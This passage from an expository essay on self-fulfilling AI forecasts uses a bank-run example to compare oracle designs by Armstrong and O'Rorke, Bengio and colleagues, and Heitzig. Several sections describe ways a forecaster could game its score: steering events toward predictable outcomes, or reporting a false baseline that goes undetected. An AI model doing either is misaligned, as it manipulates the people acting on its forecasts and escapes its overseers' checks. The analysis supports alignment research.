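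A second oracle causes similar trouble. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will read the other one. In the bank example, if one newspaper prints q, the other's best hidden forecast is f(q), so the two can agree only at a fixed point. If they take turns revising their forecasts, starting from 0.3, the forecasts move towards 0.1, as a single newspaper's do with retraining.

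One could instead ask the oracle about a world with no oracles. Rubi and Johannes doubt that answers about a world so different from ours would be useful for some purposes, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to give them. They also suggest asking what would happen if people heard from a simpler forecaster with fixed answers instead of the oracle. If the simpler forecaster always puts the risk of a run at 0.3, the oracle answers 0.246, and if it always says 0.7, the oracle answers 0.718. This avoids searching for a fixed point, but whoever picks the simpler forecaster influences the answer.

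This design also reduces the training data. If the device hides one answer in ten, the oracle learns only from that tenth of its forecasts, and people cannot use them.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers. This leaves little room for tricks or hidden messages, but the oracle still picks the entry with the best expected score. With a list of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it is indifferent between the calm bank and the ruined one. The design is safe only if whoever wrote the list already knew that every entry was safe.

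### Asking what each answer would cause

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose two main parts are a generator, which proposes hypotheses, and an estimator, which assigns them probabilities. The estimator must be neutral, even though its forecasts can affect the events it predicts.

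Their solution is to ask only hypothetical questions during training. The trainers ask the estimator how likely an event would be if it answered q, and repeat the question for different values of q. In the bank example, a good estimator would reply 0.081 for an announcement of 0, 0.1 for an announcement of 0.1, 0.246 for an announcement of 0.3, and so on along the whole reaction function.

To see why this removes the preference, let r be the estimator's reply to the question about q. If the newspaper then prints q and keeps r to itself, the expected score for the reply is

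S(r, f(q)) = G(f(q)) − d(r, f(q)).

Somebody else chose q, so the reply can't change the first term, which measures how predictable the outcome is. The estimator can affect only the second term, which it reduces to zero by replying f(q). Heitzig's objection to hidden answers doesn't apply, because the question is about a world in which people have read q.

An editor who sees the whole curve can find the three accurate forecasts herself and print 0.1 if she wants the bank to survive. A person then makes the choice instead of a machine, and the public can at least hold her responsible. But she can also see from the curve that printing 1 would make a run almost certain, and she could profit from that if she had bet against the bank.

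She can't avoid the choice by printing the curve itself. Each point on the curve applies to depositors who have read a single number. Depositors who saw the whole curve would learn that the newspaper considers both 0.1 and 0.9 possible, and they might react differently than they would to any one number.

The estimator must also get the curve right, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. We can observe outcomes only for the forecast people actually receive, so the newspaper would have to announce 0.9 to check that doing so leads to a 0.9 risk. Confirming this to within five percentage points would take about 140 similar banks, and about 125 of them would suffer runs if the estimate were right. In practice the estimator would have to infer most of the curve from related cases, such as how depositors reacted to other kinds of news, and no one knows how well it could do that.

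### Keeping consequences out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a longer and more mathematical paper from the same project. It describes how to train an estimator, called the Predictor, that has no stake in the outcome.

The Predictor must treat a published forecast as an intervention, meaning something set from outside, and not as evidence. Suppose the newspaper normally prints a risk of 0.9 only when it has seen something alarming in the bank's accounts. A reader who sees 0.9 should then suspect that the accounts are bad. But when the Predictor works out what would happen if somebody set the printed figure to 0.9, the figure is not evidence about the accounts. The Predictor should change its view of what depositors will do next, but not its view of the bank's past.

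The training rules forbid any training signal that depends on what the forecasts bring about. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of past records to give the probabilities that follow from those records and its initial assumptions. If people react to its published forecasts, the results can't reward or penalise it during that training run. They may enter a later dataset only as ordinary facts.

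The ban also prevents developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after publication, because the winner might be the version that made events easiest to predict. This closes the loophole that population-based training opened in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. But the rule is demanding, because people normally use a forecaster's published track record to decide whether to trust it.

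In this design, ordinary program code called the scaffold chooses which answer people receive, instead of the Predictor. The scaffold searches for a fixed point, meaning a q that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If there are several, the scaffold picks one by criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, preferring the candidate with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would be 0.1 in the bank example.

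A guardrail can also withhold a forecast. It compares the predicted risk of harm with and without the forecast, and blocks the forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. If the risk of a run is 0.3 when the newspaper prints no forecast, printing 0.9 raises the log-odds by 3.0, printing 0.6 raises them by 1.3 and printing 0.1 lowers them. A limit of 1 would block the two higher forecasts.

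These rules need care when no accurate forecast exists. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast with the smallest error. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 70 per cent is off by 20 points, and any higher forecast is off by at least 50. The scaffold would choose 70 per cent, as a score-maximising oracle would, and nine in ten of these patients would die. If silence also leaves them without extra care, the forecast does no more harm than silence, so the guardrail allows it. Under a rule that put preventing harm first, the scaffold would announce a figure above 70 per cent and most of the patients would survive, but the forecast would be off by at least 50 points.

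The paper's central theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors get past the guardrail and cause serious harm. Suppose all randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by approximate training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The theorem states that the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in ten thousand.

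The proof takes only a few lines because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is small because the harms they have in mind require a great many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each, and the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000 exchanges. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20000. They add that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

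The bank example doesn't fit this argument, because one printed figure is enough to cause the run and the figure of 0.9 is not a mistake. A perfect Predictor would correctly report that announcing 0.9 leads to a risk of 0.9. To cover such cases, Bengio and colleagues separately assume that even a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough over its whole period of use. The depositors' protection depends on the scaffold's rule for choosing among accurate forecasts, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that rule is a good one.

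The paper also defines neutrality as a kind of symmetry. If two futures look equally likely before any evidence, swapping them shouldn't change the forecasts. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore self-fulfilling. An oracle could steer the marker towards 10 by forecasting steps to the right whenever the marker was below 10 and to the left whenever it was above. The symmetry condition prevents this, because the forecast at any position must be the mirror image of the forecast at the opposite position. As Bengio and colleagues note, it does not prevent steering towards zero.

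The mirror condition alone also doesn't prevent steering towards predictability. An oracle could put the chance of a step to the right at 3/4 everywhere to the right of zero and at 1/4 everywhere to the left. These forecasts are mirror images, they come true, and they get an expected quadratic score of 0.625, the highest possible for an accurate forecast here. A scoring rule that treats left and right alike creates a symmetrical preference, so a symmetry test can miss it. The ban on rewarding the effects of published forecasts should stop the Predictor from learning such a preference.

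### Breaking the tie by rule or by lot

To choose the least harmful forecast, the scaffold needs a definition of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a tie-break that doesn't need one, "picking one which commits the least about the future". They don't define commitment, but one interpretation, perhaps not theirs, is to choose the accurate forecast with the highest entropy.

In the bank example, this rule selects 0.6, which gives the town a 60 per cent chance of a run when an equally accurate forecast would have given it a 10 per cent chance. The middle fixed point is also the unstable one, and it is hard to locate. If depositors were more nervous, so that a run was one percentage point more likely at every printed figure, the accurate middle forecast would become more reassuring, falling from 0.6 to about 0.56.

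A maximum-entropy rule reverses the score-maximiser's preference instead of removing it. An oracle that followed the rule would favour close elections and treatments with uncertain outcomes wherever its forecasts could bring them about. The forecast the rule selects also depends on the wording of the question. In the earlier example where a run could leave the town in any of eight situations, the rule selects the lower risk of a run if the question covers only the run itself, but the higher risk if it also covers what follows.

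Choosing a fixed point at random does not favour the most extreme one. If the newspaper picks one of the three fixed points at random, the chance of a run is the average of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, or about 0.53. Retraining from a random starting point is roughly equivalent. Oesterheld and colleagues think forecasters trained by such methods would probably be safer than ones that maximise their score.

The table compares these rules for the bank, assuming a baseline of 0.3 for the oracle with hidden answers.

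| How the figure is chosen | Figure printed | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected quadratic score | 1 | 0.95 |
| Score for hidden answers only | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Accurate forecast with the highest entropy | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Lot among the accurate forecasts | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Retraining from a random start | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Accurate forecast with the least harm | 0.1 | 0.10 |

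The last rule does best because only it takes into account that runs are bad. A lottery's neutrality is a poor reason to give a sound bank a better-than-even chance of collapse. A lottery is also hard to audit, since a single draw can't show whether the device was fair.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig thinks the mistake is requiring the oracle to report a single probability. A capable system might learn to exploit any method of choosing among several accurate answers, so he proposes to "take away the choice rather than the influence". The oracle would instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule.

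In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much funding she gets and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would prove correct once announced, although 0.8 is unstable. Her question doesn't specify which of the three the oracle should choose.

If the only requirement is that the true probability lies inside the set once the oracle has announced it, the oracle still has to choose, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass. The range from 0 to 1 always passes too, but it gives the founder no information.

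Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader who hears "0.1 to 0.3" may settle on 0.2, or on the upper half of the range, and act on that. Let f(C′) be the true probability when people act on C′ as though it had been the oracle's answer. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In words, however readers narrow the answer C, the resulting probability stays inside C, and every value in C results from some way of narrowing it. The empty set counts as a subset of C. Heitzig interprets f(∅) as the probability that results if the oracle declines to answer, and uses it as his baseline.

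Many sets may pass this test too, but now there is always a smallest one. Let F(C) be the set of all probabilities that can result when readers act on some part of C. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C can only enlarge F(C) or leave it unchanged, which makes F monotone. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone mapping of this kind has a smallest fixed point, a set with F(C) = C that lies inside every other such set.

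A set C is closed off if F(C) lies within C, so that no way of narrowing C leads outside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is closed off, so at least one such set exists. Let M be the overlap of all closed-off sets. Because M lies inside each closed-off set C, F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. This holds for every C, so F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also closed off and must contain M. F(M) and M are therefore equal. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used, this argument doesn't need people's reactions to be continuous.

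One can also build the smallest set from below. The construction starts with the baseline, adds the probability that results from announcing it, then repeatedly adds the results of announcing every combination of the values found so far. If the bank's baseline is 0.3, the first additions are 0.246 and 0.195, and continuing to announce single figures gives values that approach 0.1.

To keep the answer simple, Heitzig restricts it to intervals. He assumes that the resulting probability varies continuously with a single announced figure and never falls when that figure rises. He also assumes what he calls no overshoot, meaning that the reaction to an announced range always lies within the range of reactions to the individual figures in it. He proves that the answer then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that someone would reach by asking repeatedly, starting from the baseline and feeding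 each answer back in.

With a baseline of 0.3, the newspaper would therefore print "10 to 30 per cent". Depositors who settle on any part of the range produce a risk between 0.1 and 0.246, and those who ignore the forecast produce the baseline of 0.3, so the printed range is correct in every case. With a baseline of 0.7, the newspaper would print "70 to 90 per cent" instead. The bank's reaction function falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.007, but this doesn't affect the result because the calculation never uses forecasts that low.

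The rule doesn't favour high or low probabilities, but it can still do damage. If the baseline is 0.7, publishing the range raises the risk of a run to between 0.718 and 0.9. Heitzig accepts this because people consult an oracle to be influenced by it, but the depositors might reasonably wish that the newspaper had printed nothing.

The smallest set can also leave out accurate forecasts. In the bank example, "10 to 30 per cent" omits 0.6 and 0.9. Heitzig offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every accurate single forecast. For the bank, this set is "10 to 90 per cent", whether the baseline is 0.3 or 0.7. That range is nearly useless to a depositor, and it leaves the public to settle on a figure by rumour or guesswork. Heitzig leaves open which variant is better.

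In his worked version of the start-up example, the no-overshoot assumption fails. The baseline is 0.4, and a wide range unsettles the founder, which moves her chance of success back towards 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated values up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because asking repeatedly, starting from 0.4, leads down to 0.1. The even-handed answer is 0.10 to 0.90, and a founder who hears it has about a 0.41 chance of success.

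The method extends to questions with three or more outcomes, where the answer is a region of possible forecasts. If people react linearly, this is the smallest convex region that contains every step of the path from the baseline. The path may run almost straight to the equilibrium, zigzag across it or spiral in. Heitzig shows that a computer can find an approximate answer in a limited number of steps by rounding the region outwards, like widening a range to whole percentages.

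### Who sets the baseline

A forecast that gives a range of probabilities is hard to score. If the oracle puts the chance of a bank run at 10 to 30 per cent, both a run and a quiet week are consistent with its forecast. A rule that rewarded narrow ranges would encourage the oracle to claim more precision than it has, and one that rewarded ranges for being right would favour "0 to 100 per cent", which is always right.

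Heitzig avoids this problem by never scoring the set. A neural network predicts the probability that would follow each possible announcement, and a separate search program uses those predictions to find the smallest set. After the newspaper prints the set, the network receives an ordinary proper score for its prediction about that announcement. Heitzig thinks the search could break ties in Bengio and colleagues' scaffold, although their scaffold publishes a single answer and his rule produces a set.

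This setup has the same problem as hypothetical questions, since only the announcement that people actually read gets tested. It also has to cover far more possible announcements, with 5,151 ranges in whole percentages compared with 101 single figures. If the no-overshoot assumption can be relied on, the ranges can be reduced to their endpoints.

The baseline is the untested prediction that matters most. At the bank, the answer jumps when the baseline crosses 0.6. If the network estimates it at 0.59, the newspaper prints "10 to 59 per cent"; at 0.61, it prints "61 to 90 per cent". Heitzig defends the jump because repeated asking does start to lead to a different equilibrium at that point. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a small error in a number nobody has measured can still decide whether the town reads good news or bad.

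A network could exploit this to raise its score. Suppose the true baseline is 0.3 but the network reports 0.9. Because 0.9 is a fixed point, the search returns 0.9 alone, the newspaper prints it, and the risk of a run becomes 0.9. The network has predicted that risk correctly, and its expected score is 0.82. If it had reported 0.3, the newspaper would have printed "10 to 30 per cent", the risk would have been between 0.1 and 0.246, and the expected score would have been between 0.63 and 0.82. The false baseline would never be detected, because it describes what happens when the newspaper stays silent, and the newspaper didn't. Heitzig requires that no training signal pass back through the search's choice of set, which should stop ordinary gradient training from teaching the network to misreport the baseline. Selection between networks by their total scores could still favour those that do.

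Other people can move the baseline too. Someone who wanted the bank to fail could spread a rumour that raised the baseline from 0.55 to 0.65 before the newspaper asked its question. Even an honest oracle would then publish "65 to 90 per cent".

The newspaper could measure the baseline by occasionally withholding its forecast at random, which Armstrong and O'Rorke's design already requires. But depositors who notice that today's forecast is missing may behave differently from depositors who never expected one. If the newspaper printed a risk for every bank in the county except one, the omission could itself start a run on that bank.
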